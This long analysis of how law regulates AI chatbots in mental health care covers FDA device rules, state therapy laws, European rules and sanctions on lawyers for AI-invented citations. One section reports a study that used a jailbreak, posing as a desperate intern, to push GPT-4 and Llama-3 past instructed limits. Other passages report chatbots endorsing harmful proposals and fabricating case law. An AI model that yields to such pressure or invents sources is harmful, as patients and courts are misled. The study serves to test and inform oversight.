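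Enforcement discretion gives companies less security than an exclusion written by Congress, because the FDA can change its policy by revising nonbinding guidance. For example, six months after sending WHOOP a warning letter, the FDA revised its wellness guidance to allow some wearables to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes, although Congress had not changed the law.

Most mental health apps on the market are wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records opposing views on these products from a public hearing. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research centre, argued that wellness and treatment overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, said that well-designed wellness products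 carry little risk and that current FDA policy already deals with it. Hull's company would benefit from that policy. Zuckerman's objection is stronger for chatbots than for older apps, because a chatbot will usually follow the user into more serious topics, while a "skill of the day" stays the same whatever the user is going through.

### The exemption for professionals' software

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. A software function falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

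1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

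The exemption can depend on small differences between types of data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. By the same reasoning, a patient's sleep diary would probably count as medical information, but software that diagnoses sleep apnoea from recorded breathing patterns would not be exempt.

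The guidance defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Examples include doctors, nurses, pharmacists, clinical social workers and psychologists, but not a life coach without such a credential. Occupational licensing therefore helps determine which software is a regulated product. The guidance asks makers to identify the professionals their software is intended for, but sets out no procedure for checking users' licences.

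Even when the user is a professional, the software must inform their judgment without replacing or directing it. It may list or rank treatments but not give a specific instruction. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software may, for example, recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

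Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, according to the guidance, although the FDA may still choose not to regulate low-risk functions. For example, a program might read a sleep diary and suggest a six-hour window in bed. If it shows a psychologist the calculation and the guideline behind it, and flags that the patient's seizure history is missing, it could qualify for the exemption. The same program, making the same calculation, is a device if the company sells it directly to patients as a treatment for insomnia.

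The difference makes sense if the psychologist checks the suggestion. The psychologist can ask about mania and answers to a licensing board for the result, so there is less need for the FDA to check the program. But people tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, a problem known as automation bias. The FDA thinks this gets worse under time pressure, so it does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions. For example, software that warns a doctor of possible sepsis still counts as a device, because the doctor may have no time to question it.

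Two of the guidance's examples show what reviewing the basis means in practice. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It is not a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it provides neither the reports nor the closest matches. Even if the two rankings are equally good, the programs are classified differently because only the first gives the doctor enough information to disagree with its ranking.

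*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a June 2026 article, argues that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, cannot meet this criterion. A model's answer comes from a long series of probability calculations that no clinician can inspect. If a doctor asks for an explanation, the model just generates more text. Citations do not fully solve the problem, since the model may invent a source or cite a real one that does not support the claim.

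The FDA's guidance includes AI among the methods that a maker may describe to users, and it recommends describing the general approach, the data and the validation. It also allows for the possibility that the software is complex or proprietary. A doctor can compare the model's recommendation with a cited guideline without knowing how the model produced it. But a doctor who has to read every source may not save much time by using the software.

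Professionals have also objected to carrying the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers asked the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is reasonable for testing a model across thousands of cases, but only the clinician can ask the patient a question that the software missed.

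### Whether chatbots stay within the exemption

A company might hope to qualify for the exemption by instructing a general-purpose model to follow the FDA's criteria. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. They also told it that it could offer recommendations to a professional but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency.

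The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each scenario they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. They then tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make the model break its rules, by posing as a desperate intern unsure what to do. They ran every scenario five times, which produced 25 emergency answers per model for each version of the instructions.

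All the final answers about preventive care followed the rules. In the emergencies, 100 percent of GPT-4's answers and 52 percent of Llama-3's were "device-like", because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. The jailbreak was mostly unnecessary, and GPT-4 gave fewer device-like answers after it, 80 percent with the basic instructions and 68 percent with the examples. For Llama-3 the figures were 36 and 76 percent.

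Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, since the article lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either. But a device-like answer can be what someone needs. A bystander at an opioid overdose should call for help and give naloxone, and a chatbot that withheld this advice to stay within the FDA's criteria would be more dangerous. The researchers point out that the FDA has no category for software that advises bystanders.

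The experiment shows that instructions alone could not keep these models within the exemption. It does not show that GPT-4 was legally a device, because it measured the answers without considering intended use. The scoring followed the FDA's 2022 guidance, which was stricter about single recommendations than the 2026 version. The emergency results would probably be similar under the 2026 version, which still excludes urgent decisions from the exemption.

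The researchers suggest that the FDA might need a way to authorise general decision support without tying approval to a single medical use, or that it could assess the company instead of each product. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test a product with such broad uses, and that approving companies would give uncertain guarantees about any particular product.

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now old, and later tests have measured different things. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos and colleagues had doctors assess 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The doctors found problems in 21.6 percent of Claude's answers and 43.2 percent of Llama's. They rated 5 percent of Claude's answers unsafe, against 13 percent for both GPT-4o and Llama. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial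 Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a later experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. People who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources, although the models did well when tested alone. These studies concern the safety and usefulness of the advice, so they do not establish how often current models would break the FDA's criteria.

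### What the FDA has authorised

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but its executive summary states that none was for mental health. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, made the narrower claim at that month's advisory committee meeting that none used generative AI for mental health conditions. Her claim is easier to defend because the FDA has authorised software that analyses patient data to help diagnose autism in children. The agency had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. The therapy chatbot Woebot closed in 2025 without FDA authorisation as a treatment.

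The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Members instead considered an imaginary product, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes as a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They thought it could widen access to treatment, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing it and to agree on a plan in case their symptoms worsened.

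The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription and letting it diagnose depression by itself. Committee members were more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They also suggested that trials might need to show that the chatbot performed as well alone as with a human involved. These demanding conditions would apply only to a company that sells its chatbot as a treatment. The committee had excluded general-purpose chatbots from its discussion, although people were already using them for the same problems.

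A month later, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a patient-facing language model. The app talks to adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text and tells them how much insulin to take. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The company announced the clearance in June 2026.

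The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc shows that the model has little discretion over insulin treatment. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings, and the software applies that rule to the readings. UpDoc is a Class II device, available only on prescription, and the FDA compared it with d-Nav, an earlier system for managing insulin. The company supplied software documentation and evidence that patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but no clinical studies. The FDA also approved in advance certain changes the company can make, such as adding languages, as long as the dosing rules stay fixed.

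This design removes the main danger, that a language model might invent a dose, but a fixed rule will still give the wrong dose if the software records the wrong blood glucose reading. UpDoc is also a limited precedent for therapy chatbots, because the conversation is the treatment in talking therapy and a company can't separate the two as it can separate a conversation from an insulin calculation.

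The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices could lead to new rules. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes assessing risk on two scales: how independently the device acts, and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. A chatbot that treats depression on its own would score high on both. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but insists that it apply only to software that already meets the legal definition of a device. The scales would then not cover a chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments.

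### State laws based on what chatbots do

Some state laws depend more on how a chatbot behaves than on what its maker claims about it. Utah's HB 452 took effect in May 2025, New York's law on AI companions in November 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026.

| Law | Chatbots it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Generative AI that talks with users much as a therapist would, if the company presents it as help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe it offers that | Tell users that it is AI; do not sell their health information; limit advertising in conversations |
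| New York's companion law | AI designed to simulate a lasting human relationship, which remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind them that it is not human |
| California SB 243 | AI that gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Have a protocol for suicidal users; disclose that it is AI if users could be misled; add protections for minors, including reminders to take breaks |

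Utah's law still takes the company's claims into account, but a disclaimer does not exempt a company if reasonable people would believe that its chatbot offers therapy. The law does not cover software that only plays scripted material, such as a guided meditation. It also gives companies a legal defence if they adopt a detailed safety policy that licensed therapists helped write. It is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not sell it as a therapist but many people use it for emotional support.

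New York's definition requires a system designed to simulate a relationship. It probably covers Character.AI, the companion service that Pennsylvania sued, more easily than a general assistant. California's definition is broader because it depends on what the system can do. ChatGPT can remember users and talk to them about their lives, so it may well qualify even if most people use it for work. California's law exempts chatbots that a business uses only for tasks such as customer service, but ChatGPT has other uses. California also lets people sue if a violation injures them, whereas the attorney general enforces New York's law.

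These laws can apply to chatbots that the FDA leaves alone, but they require much less than device law does. If a user asks how to treat insomnia, none of them requires the company to prove that the chatbot's answer works or that the chatbot asks about seizures. If the same user mentioned suicide, the New York and California laws would matter because they require the company to be prepared to respond.

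*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) proposes regulating language models as medical devices whenever they provide therapy-like functions. Developers could then no longer use disclaimers to avoid regulation. But it would be hard to decide when a general assistant qualifies as a medical device. If one comforting conversation were enough, almost every general-purpose chatbot would need clearance. Requiring a pattern of use instead would mean giving regulators access to conversations that users expect to stay private.

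### Europe and Britain

The European Union also starts from the maker's purpose, which its Medical Device Regulation calls the "intended purpose". Regulators find it in the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's clinical evaluation. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of chatbots for patients, explains that a chatbot's purpose determines whether it is a medical device, whatever technology it uses. The technology then affects validation, since a chatbot that chooses from fixed answers is easier to validate than one that writes new ones.

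The EU has no general exemption like the American one for professionals' software. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it helps doctors prescribe by checking a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses. Under the FDA's guidance, by contrast, software that alerts a professional to drug interactions can be exempt. European law therefore relies less on the doctor to catch a program's mistakes.

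Prof. Valmed is a European product that has gone through this process. It helps professionals with diagnosis and treatment by using a version of ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published research. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 2025 the product became the first language model certified in Europe as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of the four main risk levels. A similar tool in the United States might not need FDA review if it met the four criteria.

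The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules, which covers both providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that decision-support AI counts as high-risk under the Act if it needs assessment as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and document how it works, and the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the system.

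ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not certified medical devices in Europe, so a psychologist who asks one of them about insomnia does not normally take on the duties of a high-risk deployer. A clinic that builds its own treatment service on ChatGPT might take on the provider's duties, because the Act assigns these to a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Someone asking for personal advice at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal use, but the provider must still make sure that people know they are talking to an AI.

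Britain left the EU before the EU's current device regulation took effect, and Great Britain's rules still derive from older European directives. These place much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can usually declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, Britain's counterpart to the FDA, has proposed moving more software into higher classes. Whether software counts as a device still depends on the purpose its maker intends. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a language model intended to inform patients' diagnosis or treatment is likely to be a device. One that offers only general health information may fall outside device law, though its maker must still comply with data-protection and consumer law.

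## What AI laws require of licensed professionals

Medical device law rarely affects a psychologist who asks ChatGPT for ideas, but a state can restrict that use through her licence. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI in therapy in 2025 and that five more states followed in 2026. Tennessee's law only restricts claims about AI, while the other six states also limit how therapists may use it. Lawyers, by contrast, can generally use any AI tool, but courts punish them if they file false material it produced.

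### The Illinois act

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, limits how licensed therapists use AI. Separately, it forbids anyone, including a company, from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

The limits on therapists apply to "licensed professionals", who include clinical psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and psychiatric nurses with advanced training. The definition also covers anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so the limits on AI do not apply to them. Read literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, because the act reserves therapy for "licensed professionals". The legislature is very unlikely to have intended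 that, and a court would probably avoid that reading.

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding outside resources for a client. Neither may involve "therapeutic communication", meaning an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. The definition is broad enough to include reassuring a client who is upset. The professional keeps full responsibility for whatever the AI produces.

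The act also names four things that a licensed professional may not let AI do:

1. decide anything about a client's therapy on its own
2. hold therapeutic communication of any kind directly with a client
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
4. detect emotions or mental states

The wording on treatment plans seems to let a psychologist ask a chatbot to draft one. In the insomnia example, she could ask ChatGPT to suggest a starting sleep window, check for seizures and mania herself, and then use the suggested window. But she could not give the client a chatbot that asks those questions and sets the window. The ban on detecting emotions is stricter because it makes no exception for output that the professional reviews. Using software that estimates from a client's voice whether he is depressed would violate it, even if the psychologist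 treated the estimate as one piece of evidence among several.

A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support needs the client's written consent, which the client can later withdraw. She must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. Accepting a general terms-of-use document does not count as consent. Because the duty depends on recording or transcription, a therapist who writes her own notes after a session and asks an AI to tidy them does not seem to need consent under this act, although privacy law may still restrict what she does.

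The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each. The act does not define a single violation, which matters for a company whose chatbot holds thousands of conversations a day. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have lived through similar problems, and public self-help material that does not "purport to offer therapy".

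Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, supports the act but doubts that a $10,000 fine will deter companies. In IGPA's September 2025 *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, she cited some apps' departure from the state, rather than any fines paid, as evidence that the law was already working. The limits on therapists are harder to enforce than the ban on companies. An investigator can find an app by its advertising, but a therapist's use of a chatbot is private, and the client may not know enough to complain.

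The act's stated purpose is only to protect people who seek therapy. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he gave a second aim, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" (quoted in Rinehart, 2025, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*). Rinehart concludes that the law mixes safety with economic protectionism. The safety concern may still be sincere, since a law can protect both patients and jobs. But the governor's statement is a reason to ask what each restriction adds to safety, especially where the act stops therapists from using AI that they supervise themselves.

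### Whether the ban on unlicensed therapy covers ChatGPT

The Illinois act forbids unlicensed companies to provide or advertise therapy, which it defines as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Its purpose clause also mentions "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Talking to ChatGPT may well improve some people's mental health, so on the broadest reading, OpenAI breaks the law whenever ChatGPT helps an anxious user in Illinois calm down.

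A narrower reading seems more likely to succeed. The phrase "provided to" suggests that the purpose of the service matters, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. The broad reading could also outlaw meditation apps and mood-tracking journals, which Rinehart lists among the law's unclear cases. The exemption for self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy supports the narrower reading, although legislators may have been thinking of books and websites that don't respond to the reader. Gerke's interview with IGPA describes the act as stopping companies from marketing AI as a therapist, while people can still turn to ChatGPT for similar conversations. If the state tried to stop those conversations, it would also face the free-speech objections that rules on advice raise.

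The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is clearer. It bans AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The ban probably doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond to users in distress, which falls short of programming it to deliver therapy, though a regulator could argue otherwise.

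Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* said the bill would ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace therapists. But the law that passed bans offering therapy without a licensed professional, in terms close to those of Illinois's law, so it leaves the same doubt about whether it covers a company that never says it offers therapy.

### How five other states differ

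Nevada, Maine, Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont also regulate both therapists and companies, but they give therapists very different amounts of freedom.

| State | Who is bound | What is barred | What is allowed | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI companies; mental health professionals, including psychiatrists; public schools | AI specifically programmed to give mental health care; professionals' use of AI in treating patients directly | Administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising notes | A state health division, with penalties up to $15,000 per violation; licensing boards |
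| Maine | Anyone offering therapy; certain licensed therapists | Therapy without a licensed professional; therapeutic conversations between AI and clients; unreviewed treatment plans | Administrative and supplementary support; research that follows federal rules | Licensing boards; action under the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Colorado | Therapists; anyone who presents AI as therapy | Therapeutic conversations between AI and clients unless the therapist takes part live; unreviewed treatment plans | Support tasks, training, approved research, and wellness tools that do not treat disorders | Licensing boards; action under consumer-protection law |
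| Rhode Island | Anyone offering therapy; licensed therapists | Therapy without a licensed professional; AI that determines treatment, or treats people who have no established relationship with the therapist | Support tasks, approved research and FDA-cleared tools | The state's health office can investigate |
| Vermont | Companies and other entities; mental health professionals, including physicians and peer supporters | Mental health services that no professional provides | AI use that the professional reviews and approves; approved research; FDA-authorised software that a professional prescribes or recommends | Attorney general, private lawsuits and licensing boards |

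Nevada is the strictest with professionals. Its law forbids them to use AI "in connection with providing" care directly to a patient and permits only administrative support, which excludes treatment suggestions even if a psychologist reviews them. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, guidance from the state's social workers' association, nevertheless tells members that they may use AI tools to help with therapy and assessment. That policy is sensible, but it has little support in the law's text, and a social worker who relied on it would risk discipline for unprofessional conduct.

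Maine's law closely follows Illinois's. It took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the *Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) from MHA, the state's hospital association. Orrick's *Maine* lists three things a therapist may not let AI do, which match the first three in Illinois's law. Licensing boards still have to write detailed rules, and the legislature must approve them. The Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) adds that clients keep their right to sue over harm caused by a therapist's use of AI.

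The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services*, in force since August 2026, allows AI to talk to a client only while the therapist is taking part, and reading the transcript afterwards is not enough. A therapist could therefore have a client rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot during a session, but could not assign a chatbot to deliver therapy overnight. The law also expressly allows AI to collect questionnaires and track sleep. Therapists cannot end a client's therapy because the client refuses to let an AI record sessions.

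Colorado exempts software that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if the software "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". Companies normally seek FDA authorisation to make a treatment claim. A chatbot cleared to treat depression would therefore fail this condition, while a product that the FDA considers too low-risk to regulate could meet it. The text mostly helps wellness tools, although the legislature may have wanted to help regulated products.

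The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) goes further in allowing AI to talk to clients. A therapist may permit these conversations once she has agreed to treat the client and the client has consented, and she does not have to be present. Illinois holds the therapist fully responsible for the AI's output, whereas Rhode Island makes her responsible for clinical judgment and reasonable oversight but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". That seems fairer to a therapist who cannot inspect the model, but a client harmed by a bad answer would need another way to hold the vendor responsible.

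Rhode Island's law is also the only one of the six that deals with clients who use chatbots on their own. If a client mentions doing so, the therapist may discuss the software and offer guidance, and must monitor the client's safety and explain the software's risks. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) predicts that this will be difficult in practice because the act does not define adequate monitoring. Enforcement also looks weak. The state can investigate any violation, but the act's penalties apply only to breaches of confidentiality, so a company that broke the law by selling AI therapy in Rhode Island would not face a fine under it.

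The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives professionals the broadest permission. They may use AI within their scope of practice if the tool complies with federal health privacy law and they review and approve any mental health services. The act makes "prohibited use" of AI unprofessional conduct, but its only express prohibition applies to corporations and other entities. A licensing board would therefore have to infer from the permission that a psychologist who doesn't review the AI's work is breaking the rules. The state's AI advisory council must report by 15 January 2027 on whether the legislature should change anything.

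### Prescribing a therapy chatbot in Illinois and Vermont

Suppose the FDA authorised a chatbot that treats depression, and a psychologist prescribed it for a client to use at home between sessions.

In Illinois she would probably break the law by allowing AI to interact directly with a client in therapeutic communication. The act makes no exception for FDA-authorised products, for good evidence that the chatbot works, or for close monitoring of the client's progress. Her best defence would be that a client's home is not a "clinical or professional setting", but that argument is weak if the chatbot is part of her treatment plan. The penalty could reach $10,000.

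A psychiatrist who prescribed the same chatbot would avoid the limits on therapists, because the act excludes physicians from its definition of licensed professionals. The company might still violate the act by offering therapy that no "licensed professional" conducts. It could argue that federal product law overrides the state's rule, as the judge held when Massachusetts banned Zohydro, a drug the FDA had approved after a full review. But a chatbot that the FDA cleared as equivalent to an earlier device would have less protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that such a finding did not block injury claims under state law.

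Vermont's law covers this situation almost exactly. It permits software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. The law is unclear only on whether the psychologist must also review what the chatbot says. The general rule requires her to approve any mental health services, which she could not do for a chatbot that answers a client at two in the morning. The more natural reading is that prescribing an authorised product counts as approval, since otherwise the provision would achieve very little.

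The FDA's review therefore changes the psychologist's legal position in Vermont but not in Illinois. Vermont accepts the agency's check on the product combined with the professional's judgment about the client, while Illinois relies on a human therapist for every therapeutic exchange.

### The life coach and the psychologist

*Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*, published by R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that Illinois has restricted the people best able to supervise AI. A therapist there may not include a chatbot in a treatment plan as a journaling assistant, a partner for practising social skills or a guide to anxiety exercises, however carefully she monitors it. R Street says a life coach without a mental health licence can guide a client through a chatbot session, while a licensed psychologist cannot.

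The comparison is partly right. The four restrictions on AI apply only to licensed professionals, so they do not bind a life coach. But R Street also lists life coaches among the act's explicit exemptions, and the act does not mention them. A coach could use a chatbot to help a client set career goals, but using one to relieve a client's depression would be offering a service to "improve" mental health, which the act reserves for licensed professionals. A pastor is a better example, because the act does exempt religious counselling. A pastor could use a chatbot in explicitly faith-based counselling for a grieving parishioner, while a psychologist could not use it with a grieving client.

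Supporters of these laws argue that a licence means little if its holder can delegate the work. Testimony to the Maine Legislature said that therapy's core tasks depend on the professional's training, experience and ethical judgment. It praised the bill for placing AI rules within the existing system of licensing boards, where practitioners already know whom they answer to. Clients are also likely to trust a chatbot more if a psychologist tells them it is suitable than if they find it themselves. This gives a state some reason to demand more of a psychologist than of an unlicensed adviser such as a pastor.

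Supporters also raise concerns about vulnerable clients. A therapist told the Maine Legislature that clients had received unhelpful advice from AI between appointments, and cited a study in which ten public chatbots endorsed harmful proposals from fictional teenagers in 32 percent of cases. The Sun Journal reported that residents at the hearing on the same bill pointed to lawsuits by families who allege that a chatbot encouraged or assisted their child's self-harm, while others said that responsible use of AI could benefit patients.

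This evidence mostly concerns people using chatbots alone. It supports stopping companies from selling untested AI as therapy, but it has little bearing on cases where a psychologist chooses the tool, watches how the client responds and can withdraw it. Supporters of Illinois's complete ban on therapeutic conversations with AI would need evidence that supervision fails, for instance because therapists trust the software too much or do not read what it tells their clients. Colorado and Vermont hold professionals accountable in less restrictive ways, which weakens the case for the ban.

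R Street also complained that Illinois's 2025 act, which did not exempt research, prevents licensed professionals from overseeing studies of AI with people who need mental health care. A later bill from the Illinois General Assembly, *An Act concerning regulation* (HB 5003), proposed an exemption for academic medical centres that would expire in 2030. An ethics board would have to approve each study, the AI could only supplement care from licensed professionals, and the centre would have to monitor conversations in real time for signs of crisis. A start-up could test its chatbot only under such a centre's supervision, and the test's main purpose could not be marketing. Maine, Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont exempted research from the start.

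### Disclosure duties and professional guidance

Other laws let professionals use AI as long as they tell people about it. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

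AB 3030 does not require disclosure if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the AI-generated message. A doctor who drafts a reply to a patient with ChatGPT and checks it before sending it does not have to mention the AI. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a licensed provider read the messages, which probably protects patients more than a notice would. But the patient cannot tell whether the doctor checked the draft carefully or only glanced at it.

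Rhode Island passed a similarly light rule in June 2026, separate from its therapy law. Nixon Peabody explains that all licensed healthcare providers and facilities must tell patients when AI documents a visit and must review the record for accuracy. The law does not restrict the treatment a doctor may recommend.

Medical boards have relied mainly on existing standards of care, which they can apply to a doctor's use of AI without a new statute. In an April 2024 report, the Federation of State Medical Boards said that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to explain why. A doctor who copies the recommendation without a reason of their own may fall below the standard of care.

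The American Bar Association, the main national association of lawyers, took the same approach in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It explains how ordinary professional duties apply to generative AI:

- Competence means understanding a tool's capabilities and limits well enough to use it, and checking its output as closely as the task requires.
- Confidentiality means getting the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that may learn from it and reveal it to others. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
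- Honesty towards courts means checking citations and correcting any false statement already made.
- Reasonable fees mean that a lawyer who bills by the hour charges for the time actually spent, even if AI made the work much faster.

The opinion requires lawyers to tell clients that they used AI only in some situations, such as when the client asks or when the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers, but most states base their rules on the association's model.

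### Sanctions on lawyers for invented citations

Lawyers are the clearest example of how a licence can regulate the use of a general-purpose chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 but imposed no penalty or duty on OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for defending them after the court questioned whether they existed.

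Later cases followed the same reasoning. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written the drafts himself and then used ChatGPT to improve them. Earlier that year, a court-appointed official in another California case ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations. The research had come from Google's Gemini and from AI products made for lawyers. The firms were responsible for the brief whichever tool had produced the errors, so the court did not have to decide how to classify the tools.

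Professional discipline does not apply to people who represent themselves, who also file invented citations. A judge can reject their filings or fine them, but they have no licence to lose. The woman whose filings led Nippon to sue OpenAI was representing herself after dismissing her lawyer.

Sanctions have probably not changed lawyers' behaviour much. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. It passed 500 decisions in autumn 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, though many involve people without lawyers. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reasoned that there would be fewer cases to cite if fines and public embarrassment worked. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar, a more serious threat to their careers than a fine.

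The count could have grown even if sanctions work, because many more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and judges and opposing lawyers now look for false citations. The share of AI-assisted briefs that contain false citations may have fallen while the total rose. Researchers cannot calculate that share from the database, because it leaves out every lawyer who checked the citations and removed the false ones.

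Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch. A brief is a public document, the other side has good reason to attack it, and anyone with a legal database can check within minutes whether a case exists. Therapy sessions lack these checks. If a psychologist in Nevada takes a treatment idea from ChatGPT, the client hears only the idea, and the licensing board is unlikely to learn where it came from.

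## The argument that rules on professionals push clients to chatbots

If Nevada stops a psychologist from using AI in treatment, her clients can still ask ChatGPT about the same problem at home. Critics of such laws argue that this can leave clients less safe than before. Slingshot AI made a version of this argument in a notice to Illinois users of its app, Ash, quoted in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025). The company complained that "misguided legislation" had shut out Ash and similar apps but not the chatbots that legislators meant to control, and that those chatbots could go on doing harm.

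### The premises and a missing step

Applied to licensed professionals, the argument has four premises:

1. The rule makes a professional's AI-assisted service scarcer, more expensive or worse.
2. Clients can reach a general-purpose chatbot that the rule does not cover.
3. Some clients move to the chatbot because of the rule.
4. The chatbot serves those clients worse than the service they lost.

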